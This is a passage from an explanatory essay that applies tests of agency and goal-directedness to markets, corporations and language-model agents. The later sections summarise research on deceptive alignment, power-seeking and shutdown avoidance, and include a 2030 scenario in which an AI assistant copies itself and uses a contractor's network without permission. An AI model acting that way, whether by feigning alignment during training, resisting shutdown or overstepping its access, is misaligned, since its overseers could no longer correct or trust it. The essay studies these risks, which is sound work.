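Ann and Ben could make such an agreement by permanently fixing their weights in Negishi's sum at one half each. Whoever received the gift of 50 baskets would pass half of it to the other, and an apple would trade for one nut in either case. The pair would respond to outside offers exactly as one consumer with the utility function $\tfrac12\ln a+\tfrac12\ln n$ would. So Soares's conclusion is possible, but the agreement has to pool the traders' wealth, which goes much further than an occasional side payment.

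It would also have to stop the traders from betting, since bets shift wealth between them again. They might stop on their own. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in theory, a rational trader facing other rational traders should trust the market price over her own belief, so she has no reason to bet. But without bets, no wealth changes hands, and the market no longer learns in the way that made it resemble a Bayesian. Traders who merge into an agent with one stable goal would need another way to combine what they know.

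Wentworth and Soares mostly agree about existing markets. Soares accepts that many present-day systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses. Wentworth came to accept that his argument assumes there are no side deals, but he still thinks the weaker description fits most of the world better. He observed that organs in a body compete for energy somewhat as traders compete for goods, but cannot negotiate.

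### One agent, many or none

Nobody who proposed the five tests applied them to markets in this way, and the results depend heavily on the kind of market.

The agent-or-device test cannot classify an exchange that collects all orders and then carries them out together at one price. The exchange's behavior fits both a mechanical rule, "choose the price at which purchases equal sales," and a goal, "choose the price that yields the largest gains, judging by the orders." The two are about equally simple and predict the same price, so the result is near one half, as it was for water running downhill. The test can, however, classify individual traders. A student who adjusts her bids during the bidding to get a better price may well count as an agent. A zero-intelligence trader counts as a device, because its one line of code explains everything it does and no goal explains why it bids 12 one moment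 and 70 the next.

A market of zero-intelligence traders gets a positive goal-directedness score. In the auction with two buyers, the decision is who gets the unit, and the utility is how much that buyer values it. The buyer who values it at 100 wins 75% of the time, which gives a score of 0.13, a little below that of the mouse that found the cheese 80% of the time. If both buyers ignore their values and bid at random between 0 and 200, the score falls to 0. Neither buyer is trying to get the unit to whoever values it most, so the positive score measures an effect of the auction's rules and the no-loss restriction.

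Under the adaptation test, a market usually contains many agents. Kenton and colleagues group decisions and utilities linked by a chain of terminal edges into one agent, and count separate chains as separate agents. A human trader would change her orders if they affected her profit differently, so each trader is an agent with her own profit as utility. The price is not a decision, because the exchange applies the same matching rule to the orders regardless of the consequences.

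A market of zero-intelligence traders contains no agents according to the test. When a unit becomes more valuable to such a buyer, the buyer's range of bids widens. But it would widen equally if the bids had no effect on anything, so the edge fails the second condition.

The adaptation test can also find a single agent if the model leaves out the traders' orders. Kenton and colleagues note that when a model omits a decision but includes the variables that directly depend on it, the procedure labels those variables as decisions instead. The price would then appear to be a decision that serves all the traders' profits at once.

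The other way is for traders to share a utility function. Kenton and colleagues note that their procedure wrongly counts a person and a robot as one agent when both work to satisfy the person's preferences, and they hope to correct this in future work. The procedure would also count Ann and Ben as one agent if they fixed their weights permanently and each acted to maximise the weighted sum of their utilities, though Soares would presumably call that result correct.

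The convergence test applies to the market as a whole and does not count agents. A double auction among people passes, since its price settles near the same value from many starting points. Among zero-intelligence traders, prices scatter again at the start of every trading period. The market in which Ann wants three apples with every nut fails outright. It has an equilibrium at one nut per apple, but the smallest disturbance moves the price away from it. If an apple costs slightly more than one nut, demand for apples exceeds supply and the price rises further. If it costs slightly less, the price keeps falling.

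The clearest case of a market as a single agent is the market of Kelly bettors under the belief interpretation. The machine's internal state is the distribution of wealth, which represents a belief about which trader is right. The interpretation is consistent because wealth moves exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. This reasoner becomes an agent if the price is treated as its output and a low log loss as its goal. The best forecast under log loss is always the probability one believes, and the price is that probability, so every output is optimal. Ann and Ben also have consistent interpretations, but only as people who are certain of their own estimates of the chance of rain and learn nothing however many Saturdays they observe.

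## Corporations

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It can own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name, and it carries on when new people replace its shareholders, directors and employees. Unlike a market, which nobody directs as a whole, it has a board and managers whose job is to decide what it does.

Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets a price as their first example of an agent. Suppose a shop pays \$2 per unit and sells $100-10p$ units a week at a price of $p$ dollars. Its weekly profit is $(p-2)(100-10p)$, which is highest at \$6. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that sales are $100-12.5p$, the best price is \$5. A shop that learns of this and cuts its price has changed its policy because its actions now affect the world differently. The edge from profit to price is also terminal, since profit affects nothing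 else in this model. If a regulator fixed what customers paid regardless of the shop's price list, the shop would have no reason to revise the list.

Kenton and colleagues say only that a firm would be likely to do this. Economists have studied how closely real firms' prices follow their customers' sensitivity to price.

### The same price in different towns

In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) used checkout-scanner records to show that most of the food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains they studied charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although the stores' customers and competitors differ widely. They estimate that customers are much more sensitive to price in some of a chain's stores than in others, and that the median chain would earn \$16 million more in profit a year if it charged the most profitable price in each store.

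The loss can still be a small share of profit. Suppose a chain owns two shops, each serving one of the two kinds of customer just described. If it charges \$6 in the first and \$5 in the second, it earns \$272.50 a week. The best single price for both is \$5.44, which earns \$266.94, or 2% less. Near the best price, a small price increase loses almost as much through lower sales as it gains through a higher margin, so a moderate pricing mistake reduces profit only slightly.

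DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss several explanations but emphasise managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. If managers charge one price because they always have, the chain is failing to pursue profit. If customers would resent paying more than people in the next town, a single price may be the most profitable policy in the long run, and the \$16 million is partly an error in the benchmark. A chain that faces the same rivals in many towns might also gain from a single national price, because it rules out local price wars. Each such explanation needs its own evidence, because with enough of them any price could count as profit-maximising.

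The adaptation test is easier to pass than the benchmark. If customers in the second town become as insensitive to price as those in the first, the chain that charges a single price raises it from \$5.44 to \$6 in both shops. Because its policy has responded to its customers, the chain counts as an agent under the test. But if the two towns exchange customers, the best price for each shop changes while the best single price stays at \$5.44. An experimenter who tried only this second change would see no response and might conclude that the chain was not an agent.

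There is some evidence that real chains respond in the first way. During the recession that began in 2007, falling house prices reduced demand in some American counties, and chains with stores there also changed their prices in distant counties.

The goal-directedness score measures how well the goal of profit predicts the same chain's prices, so a chain that loses little profit can still score low. Suppose each shop can charge only \$5 or \$6, the decision is what to charge in a randomly chosen shop, and the utility is profit. A chain that charges the better price in each shop scores 0.69, the maximum. A chain that charges \$5 in both earns 96% as much but scores 0.006, hardly more than a chain that tosses a coin. If every whole-dollar price from \$2 to \$8 is available, the chain that always charges \$5 behaves exactly as before but scores 0.93 out of a possible 1.95, because the goal of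 profit now rules out prices such as \$2 and \$3.

### An airline with three departments

In a large company, several departments may contribute to a single price. For *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) had access to the internal data and models of a large American airline. The airline's network planning, pricing and revenue management departments each supply inputs to a rule called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue-b (EMSRb), which determines the fare that customers see.

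*Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing* (Walsh, 2023) describes the procedure. The pricing department files a few fares for each flight, sometimes more than \$100 apart. Revenue management then forecasts demand, and EMSRb uses the forecast to calculate how many seats to hold back for the higher fares. In the simplest case, with fares of \$200 and \$300, the rule holds back a seat if the chance of selling it for \$300 later is above two thirds, because the expected revenue from holding it back is then more than \$200.

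EMSRb is fast enough to set prices for hundreds of thousands of flights a day because it simplifies the problem. It treats each flight separately, although a higher fare on the morning flight moves some passengers to the same airline's afternoon flight. It also does not directly account for competitors' prices. Because the fare menus are short, the airline often has no suitable fare to move to. When raising the price by \$100, about half the average one-way fare, would be worthwhile, the airline does so only about 20% of the time.

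Hortaçsu and colleagues also found mistakes unrelated to speed. The pricing department doesn't use the airline's own estimates of demand when it chooses the menu of fares, and it nearly always includes a fare that is too low by those estimates. The airline could earn more immediately, without losing later sales, by selling fewer seats at a higher fare. Revenue management's forecasts are routinely too high, so EMSRb holds back more seats for the higher fares. This removes about 60% of the underpriced tickets before customers see them.

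A much simplified version shows why it is hard to fix either mistake alone. Suppose the best fare is \$200, the pricing department's menu would lead to \$150, and the inflated forecast adds \$30, so customers pay \$180. If revenue management only corrects its forecast, the fare falls to \$150. If the pricing department only corrects its menu, the fare rises to \$230. Either correction alone moves the fare further from \$200, and the fare reaches \$200 only if both are made.

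An earlier version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* estimates that, at the real airline, correcting the departments' biases one at a time would make little difference, while coordinating the departments would raise prices and revenue. Coordination would also increase *deadweight loss*, the value lost when sales that would benefit both sides do not take place, because fewer people would fly at the higher fares. Some passengers therefore gain from the airline's lack of coordination.

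Hortaçsu and colleagues conclude that a model of the airline as a single decision-maker does not describe its prices well. They can explain the prices by modeling the departments separately, with each choosing its own inputs and unable to coordinate with the others. Olivia Natan speculated to Walsh that the airline might also be trying to build customer loyalty or avoid attention from regulators.

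The airline would still pass the adaptation test in a model containing only its fares and revenue, because it raises fares when it forecasts higher demand. But Kenton and colleagues' correctness proof requires agents to respond optimally, and neither the airline nor a chain that charges one price out of inertia does so. For such firms, the proof does not guarantee that the test has identified the right agents or goals.

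### Beliefs that belong to the company

Philosophers have also argued on other grounds that corporations are agents. In 1979 Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules about which of its members' acts count as acts of the corporation. Each director may vote for a merger for private reasons, such as hoping for a promotion. If the board follows the rules, the corporation has also decided to merge, and its reasons are those that count under its policies, such as higher profits.

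In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the ability to act on the second in light of the first. A simple robot can meet this definition, and so can a company if it has beliefs and goals of its own.

People often talk as though companies have beliefs. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, considers the claim that BP lied when it said the dispersants used to clean up an oil spill were safe. If BP lied, it believed they were unsafe, but whoever wrote the statement may have thought it was true.

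A company's beliefs cannot be defined as whatever most of its directors believe. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to build a factory, and all agree that they should build it only if the product will sell *and* the bank will lend them the money.

| | The product will sell | The bank will lend | Build the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
| Omar | yes | no | no |
| Ruth | no | yes | no |
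| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for building and votes not to build.

No other voting threshold solves the problem. Suppose the board has to take a position on every question, gives each director the same weight, and uses the same rule for each question. Then only the number of votes matters. If two votes are enough to accept a statement, one vote cannot be, because the board would then accept some statements together with their opposites. So the board accepts that the product will sell and that the bank will lend, but rejects the claim that both are true. If two votes are not enough, the board rejects a statement that has two votes and accepts its opposite, which has one. One vote is then enough, so the board accepts that both are true while rejecting each one. List and Pettit published a general theorem of this kind in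 2002.

A board that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these requirements. It can vote only on the two conditions and draw the conclusion from the results, but then it builds a factory that two of the three directors oppose. It can vote only on the factory, but then it has no agreed reasons for its decision. It can let one director decide everything. Or it can take the questions in order and stick to its earlier answers, which means that whoever sets the order can determine what the company believes. For example, if the board first votes that the product will sell and then votes not to build, it has to conclude that the bank will not lend, although two of the directors think it will.

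So a consistent company sometimes has to hold a view that most of its directors reject. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit argues that the groups we recognise as agents can make contracts and commitments with others, as individual people can. Such groups are more than fronts for their members, who have to give the group an identity of its own if it is to be as rational as an agent must be. In the factory case, a bank could hardly rely on a company that confirmed that both of its conditions for going ahead were met and then refused to proceed.

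However, the voting problem does not prove that the company has a goal, because someone who knew the directors' votes could predict every board decision with a short mechanical rule: accept each condition that a majority accepts, then apply logic. The case for treating the company as a believer is stronger for outsiders, such as a supplier or a bank, who usually do not know how the directors voted. They know what the company has said and done, and they can use this to predict its next decision only if the company is consistent.

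Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a company could begin. On Pettit's account, a set of people becomes a group agent when it undertakes to reason as a group. But it seems that only an agent can undertake something, so the group would already have to be an agent. One possible answer is that the founders undertake this as individuals. Before the company exists, Ines, Omar and Ruth can each agree, for their own reasons, to vote only on the two conditions and to accept the result. This explains how the rule starts, but not why the directors keep following it when it leads to a factory that two of them don't want.

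### A set of contracts

In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction through which owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers contract with one another. On this view, a firm's behavior, like a market's, results from many people's conflicting aims, so it is a mistake to ask what the firm itself is trying to achieve.

Jensen and Meckling supported this by analyzing what managers do when they own only part of the firm. If a manager owns all the shares, a luxurious office that costs \$10,000 reduces her wealth by \$10,000. If she has sold 90% of the shares, the office costs her only \$1,000, and she may think it worth having. Buyers of the shares foresee this and pay less for them, or pay to monitor her. The firm's spending has changed although its customers, costs and products have not. Someone who treated the firm as a single agent would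 have to say that it now cared more about offices, while Jensen and Meckling can explain the change by who bears the cost.

Contracts are central to both Pettit's account of the company and Jensen and Meckling's. Pettit holds that companies can honour contracts because they have a consistent position of their own, whereas Jensen and Meckling hold that the company is just the name that appears on all the contracts. The law alone cannot settle this, since it can also give a legal role to things that have no views. In maritime law, for example, a creditor can sue a ship, even though a ship, unlike a board, cannot decide whether to accept the terms of a loan. The airline's fares are easier to explain by what each department does than by a single aim, which supports Jensen and Meckling on one point.

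Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms could look as if they were pursuing profit even if none of them were. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an economist who assumed that they had all planned their routes would correctly predict where to find them. The economist would also be right if the petrol stations were on a different road. In the same way, competition removes firms that lose money, whatever their owners intended.

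DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between retail chains broadly match the most profitable pattern, even though differences between the stores of a single chain do not. Each chain may study its customers and choose its general price level accordingly, but the average price can also adjust without any chain changing its prices. Suppose that half of all chains always charge \$5 and the other half always charge \$6. If customers become less sensitive to price, the \$5 chains earn less, and some of them close or sell their stores to the \$6 chains, so the average price rises.

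An economist can separate these explanations by following the same chains before and after the change. If the surviving chains have raised their prices, they have adapted. If only the mix of chains has changed, the adaptation test would find no agent in a single chain. It would find one only if the model included the competition that removed the other chains. Selection cannot be very strict in this industry, since single pricing has survived, and few rivals can exploit a mistake that most chains make.

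### Where one agent ends and another begins

If a company contains several agents, the adaptation test should be able to tell them apart, but it merges agents that have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of the *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot take turns to act. The person knows what she wants, and the robot has to work it out from what she does. The test wrongly counts the two as one agent.

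The test would likewise count an airline's pricing and revenue departments as one agent if both cared only about the airline's revenue. If the airline began to reward one department for filling seats and the other for accurate forecasts, the test would count them as two, even if the same people kept working in the same offices. Treating the departments as one agent could also mislead someone predicting fares. Hortaçsu and colleagues attribute the low fares to the departments' inability to coordinate, which a common goal does not fix.

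Kenton and colleagues suggest that a later version of the test could distinguish such agents using a condition called *sufficient recall*, which an agent meets if its decision rules do not depend on one another in a circle. In the assistance game, the best way for the person to signal what she wants depends on how the robot will interpret her, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she signals. Because the two rules depend on each other, they would belong to different agents.

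Two departments could be in the same position if the pricing department knows about a rival's new route and revenue management can learn of it only from the menu of fares. How pricing should write the menu then depends on how revenue management will read it, and how revenue management should read it depends on how pricing writes it. The condition would correctly count the departments as separate agents, but it would also divide some individual people. Someone who leaves herself a note and later cannot remember what it refers to has the same problem of writing and interpreting, so she would count as two agents.

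The number of agents also depends on how much detail the model includes. Kenton and colleagues' example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. In their model, the actor's utility is $Y$, the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $R$ is the reward that follows. The critic's utility is therefore highest when its estimate matches the reward, while the actor's is highest when it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

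If the experimenter changes which actions lead to reward, the critic changes its estimates, but the actor does not change its rule as long as the critic's rule stays fixed. The test therefore finds two agents, and neither has reward as its utility. If the model omits the estimates and keeps only the action, its effects and the reward, the test finds one agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. They warn against a third, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is a fixed mechanism, because it wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

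A company could have the same structure. Suppose a forecasting department estimates the profit at each possible price and receives a bonus for accuracy, and a sales clerk must always choose the price with the highest estimate. Someone who interviewed them might find nobody who cared about profit. Yet when customers change, the estimates change, the clerk chooses a new price, and the company keeps pursuing profit. A model with only the price and the profit would be enough to show this.

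Such a model works well for this company because the forecasters are accurate and the clerk follows their advice. It works less well for the airline, whose forecasts are too high and whose menus ignore its demand estimates. A model of the airline as one agent would predict that its fares rise with demand but would get the fares themselves wrong.

### Corporations as superintelligences

If a corporation is an agent, it may be able to do more than any single person. Some writers have concluded that people already live with artificial superintelligences, meaning artificial agents far more intelligent than humans. Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small, and argued that few people had noticed that corporations were artificial agents already taking part in society. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI".

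*The UFAI among us* ("UF" stands for "unfriendly") begins with a design for an AI that would assign parts of its tasks to human workers. It asks whether such a system would be any less likely to develop goals that differ from those of the people in it, then notes that most readers probably already belong to one. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* likewise calls corporations nonhuman autonomous entities that pursue their missions without caring for people, though it adds that they have done a lot of good.

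*Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". This is a claim about where people in the technology industry get their picture of AI, and it could be true even if no corporation were intelligent.

The opposing case concerns what corporations can do. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *speed* superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, a *collective* one consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group, and a *quality* one thinks much better than people do. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than present-day human groups. *Intelligence explosion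 in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts organisations as intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences and because they are highly effective at getting results. It also reports Luke Muehlhauser's objection that organisations are less versatile than individual humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument against the comparison depends on which tasks people can divide among themselves. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a large company that played chess would probably do little better than its best player. If ten engineers each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a wing, and everyone can recognise the flaw once somebody points it out, the chance that they find it is $1-0.7^{10}\approx0.97$. Ten chess players can suggest ten moves, but choosing the best of them takes about as much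 skill as playing well.

Yudkowsky also points out that people can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals than the one it is using, which should be rare with a system far more intelligent than people. In the study by Hortaçsu and colleagues, for example, a few economists with the airline's own data could identify fares that would have earned more. Natan said that the airline could not put their solution into practice, but the obstacle she described was its own inability to coordinate its departments. *The UFAI among us* similarly concedes that corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly.

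The evidence therefore counts against calling corporations superintelligent, but not against calling them agents. A company doesn't need to be cleverer than its employees to act on a view that most of its directors reject, or to pursue profit when no department in it is trying to.

### Corporations run by AI systems

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes using corporations to give AI systems clearer boundaries. It begins with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Investigators want to know which AI was responsible, but it is not clear whether one agent was involved, or eighteen, or more.

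Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. *Thin* identity connects each act of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm and gives it a reason to behave differently.

Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*, which people would own and AI systems would run. Existing law does not allow this everywhere. Delaware, for instance, requires directors to be human. The A-corp would hold property, make contracts and appear in court. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then give limited permissions to other AI systems. This provides thin identity directly, because every act that carries the certificate can be traced to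 the owner.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone imposing it. AI systems need resources to achieve their goals, and an A-corp's resources belong to whoever controls it. If a manager shares control with an AI that has different goals, that AI may spend the resources on its own goals. They therefore expect managers to share control only with AI systems that share their goals. They also expect selection to favor this arrangement, until each A-corp has coherent goals and responds rationally to the threat of liability.

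The first part of this argument does not always hold. Suppose an AI that wants to plant trees controls \$100, and a partner that wants to map the seabed could turn this into \$250 but would insist on spending half. Sharing control would leave \$125 for trees, which is more than the AI's original \$100. People with different goals go into business together for the same reason, and the result looks more like Jensen and Meckling's set of contracts than a single agent. The AI could instead pay the partner a fee and give it only limited permissions, as the proposal allows. The AI would then have to make sure that the partner did not misuse those permissions, which is the problem shareholders have with their managers.

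The retail chains and the airline also give some reason to doubt that incentives and selection produce coherence quickly. They compete with other firms and their owners want profit, yet they still miss profits they could make. AI systems might coordinate better than the airline's departments, particularly if they are copies of one another. But the proposal depends on each A-corp changing its behaviour *because* of a possible penalty, which is what the adaptation test is meant to detect. Selection would remove an A-corp that ignored penalties until they bankrupted it, but only after it had done the harm.

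## Which properties alignment arguments rely on, and which systems have them

Arguments that AI systems could be dangerous often call those systems agents, but each argument relies on a more specific property. Depending on the argument, this could be searching among options, keeping a goal in new circumstances, predicting the effects of one's own actions, having a single coherent goal, or having power over outcomes people care about. A river, a thermostat or a company can have some of these properties without having the others.

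### Internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective stored inside the system. Training is itself a search, since it adjusts a program until the program scores well. When the resulting program also runs a search, with an objective of its own, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*.

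The two objectives can differ because training rewards only behaviour. Suppose developers reward a warehouse robot for taking boxes to the loading bay, which happens to be the brightest place in every training building. A program that plans routes to the loading bay and one that plans routes to the brightest place earn the same rewards. If someone then installs a bright lamp in the canteen, the second program will plan efficient routes to the canteen. The worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is *deceptive alignment*, in which the program can predict that training will change its objective if it scores badly. It therefore behaves as its developers want until training ends, and then pursues its own objective.

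Rivers, governors and simple thermostats do not search. The thermostat that compares several possible start times for the heater does, and so does a company that estimates its profit at several prices and picks the best. An exchange may try one price after another until purchases equal sales. Natural selection is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues use it as an example of a process that produced optimizers, namely people, but it stores no objective and can try an option only by producing a living thing.

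### A goal that persists in new circumstances

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, reports a case much like the warehouse robot. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still cleared the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often without collecting it.

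A program in a new level can get lost, which does little harm, or it can keep its skills and use them for something its trainers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues adopted the agent-or-device test to tell these failures apart. By their definition, a goal has misgeneralized if the program earns little reward in the new conditions and the agent mixture explains its behaviour there better than the device mixture does. This can happen without any internal search, since a fixed rule that maps the picture on the screen to the next move is enough.

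Several simpler systems also keep a goal in new circumstances, if the goal is described correctly. A thermostat beside a hot lamp still responds correctly to the temperature of its own metal strip while the room gets cold. Water runs downhill on any terrain, and in any stream, selection among guppies favours the traits that leave more offspring. A company usually goes on seeking profit when its customers change. A market's goal, however, changes with the wealth of its traders.

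### A model of one's own effects

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. A robot whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proved a version of this claim for decision problems with certain symmetries. Suppose a robot can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, it is best in 99 cases out of 100.

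This result counts possible goals, so we can infer little from it about the goals that training produces. Developers who reward a robot for shutting down on request, for example, are not choosing its goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow also found the general tendency weaker than many people had thought. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards keeping their options open, preserving their present desires and leaving less to chance, but found no comparable bias towards acquiring resources or improving themselves.

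Whatever its goal, a system without a model can protect itself only by luck or in ways that training or selection has already favoured. A guppy flees from a predator without any idea of its own death, because selection favoured fish that fled. To find a new method without relying on luck, such as copying itself to another computer, a system has to predict what the method would achieve.

The model also has to include the system itself. The planning thermostat can predict how its house gains and loses heat, but it has no representation of somebody unplugging it, so it cannot prefer a plan that prevents this. Similarly, a chess program may look a dozen moves ahead, but its model covers the board and not its power cable. Companies do predict threats to their survival, and they keep cash in reserve and hire lawyers to resist takeovers.

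### One goal, and the power to pursue it

If a system has one coherent goal, everything it does may serve that goal, including its apparent cooperation. Omohundro expected capable systems to become more coherent because incoherence is wasteful. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap her drink for one she prefers, can spend three pennies and end up with the drink she started with.

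But a system can avoid such losses without being capable. A thermostat has only one target, so it never pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Larger systems are often worse at avoiding these losses. The airline's departments undermine one another's prices, and bets between traders can let an outsider take goods from a market for nothing. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) reported a small survey in which people ranked animals, humans, AI models and organisations. Entities that were ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are impressions, not measurements, but they go against Omohundro's expectation.

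None of the five tests measures power over outcomes. A thermostat gets the same goal-directedness score whether it controls a bedroom heater or the cooling of a chemical plant. A river can flood and destroy a town without searching or predicting anything. Most alignment arguments rely on power combined with a predictive model and search, because a system with all three can look for ways to gain more power.

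### Language models with fixed weights

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation, outputs an action, receives the result and outputs another action. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, usually stay fixed while the loop runs.

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues argued that a trained policy is generally not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt. They explained that people reliably pass the adaptation test because people usually change what they do when suitably informed that the consequences have changed, and someone can tell them this in ordinary language. A language model can also be told this way, but a network that only receives Go positions cannot.

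Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come close to testing this. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text version of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one set of grids, the agent needed a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key in all 100 runs. In another set, which had no door, the key was useless and the agent picked it up in only 17% of runs.

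The weights were the same in both cases, so whether the agent went for the key depended largely on what the key could do. This is a small example of an instrumental goal. The agent still tended somewhat towards the useless key, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

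Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, which suggests that the agent was not just repeating moves that suited a familiar layout. They then trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's planned moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

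But taking away the door also changes what the agent sees, so a fixed rule such as "fetch a key if there is a door" would produce much the same result. A stricter experiment would keep the grid the same and change only the written rules, for instance by saying that the key now jams the door. To check the second condition for a terminal edge, the experimenter could tell the agent that it will reach the goal square whatever it does, and see whether it still cares about the key.

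If the agent passed both checks, the 2022 verdict would be wrong about its policy for the current task. The complete rule that maps every possible text to an action would still be unchanged, just as a thermostat that learns to reverse its switch can be described as following one long rule all along. The policy for the task is more useful to someone deciding what access to give the agent, because it determines what the agent will do when it learns of a new opportunity. The agent can adapt only if it reads about the change or notices it in the results of its actions, and it starts the next task without that knowledge unless the software has saved it.

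### Whether language models use the abilities they have

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{r-r_0}{r^*-r_0},$$

where $r$ is the average reward that the model earns, $r_0$ is what random choices would earn, and $r^*$ is the most that a system with the model's capabilities could earn. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

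In one task, a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average and the best pair is 17. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately enough, when that is its only task, to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. It scores $(16.2-15)/(16.8-15)=1.2/1.8\approx0.67$.

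The newer measure differs from MEG, the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, which leads it to the cheese only 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19, the same as for any mouse that reaches the cheese that often. On the newer measure it scores 1, because it can't do better with the nose it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. In some tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes despite random changes to their actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after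 measuring each once.

The models ranked similarly across the tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower after it collapsed. The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not explain the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

These results measure effort towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may also have learned in training to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and either aim would explain the missing measurements. A low score can therefore mean that the model has little motivation or that it has competing goals. The results also come from models from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

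The tower tasks also provide evidence of search. The models could list possible arrangements, work out the height of each and choose one, but they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

### The properties side by side

The following entries are about the market, the company and natural selection as whole systems, not the people and organisms in them. "Goal" means whatever goal best fits the system.

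| | Internal search | Goal persists in new circumstances | Model of its own effects | One coherent goal | Power over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | No | Yes, downhill flow | No | Trivially | Large but local |
| Simple thermostat | No | While the heater heats | No | Yes | Whatever it switches |
| Planning thermostat | Yes | While its model is right | Of the house, not of itself | Yes | Whatever it switches |
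| Engine governor | No | While the linkage is unchanged | No | Roughly | One engine |
| Natural selection | Only by trial | Yes, individuals' offspring | No | Not for the population | Very large but slow |
| Market | In some exchanges | No | No | Rarely | Very large |
| Company | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Often large |
| Language-model agent | Often, in writing | Partly | Yes, in simple tasks | Unclear | Depends on its access |

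The river delta passes the adaptation test, but it does not search and cannot predict where a new channel would lead. The go-playing network that does not look ahead is a natural candidate for "agent" on the agent-or-device test. Neither result is a sign of a mesa-optimizer.

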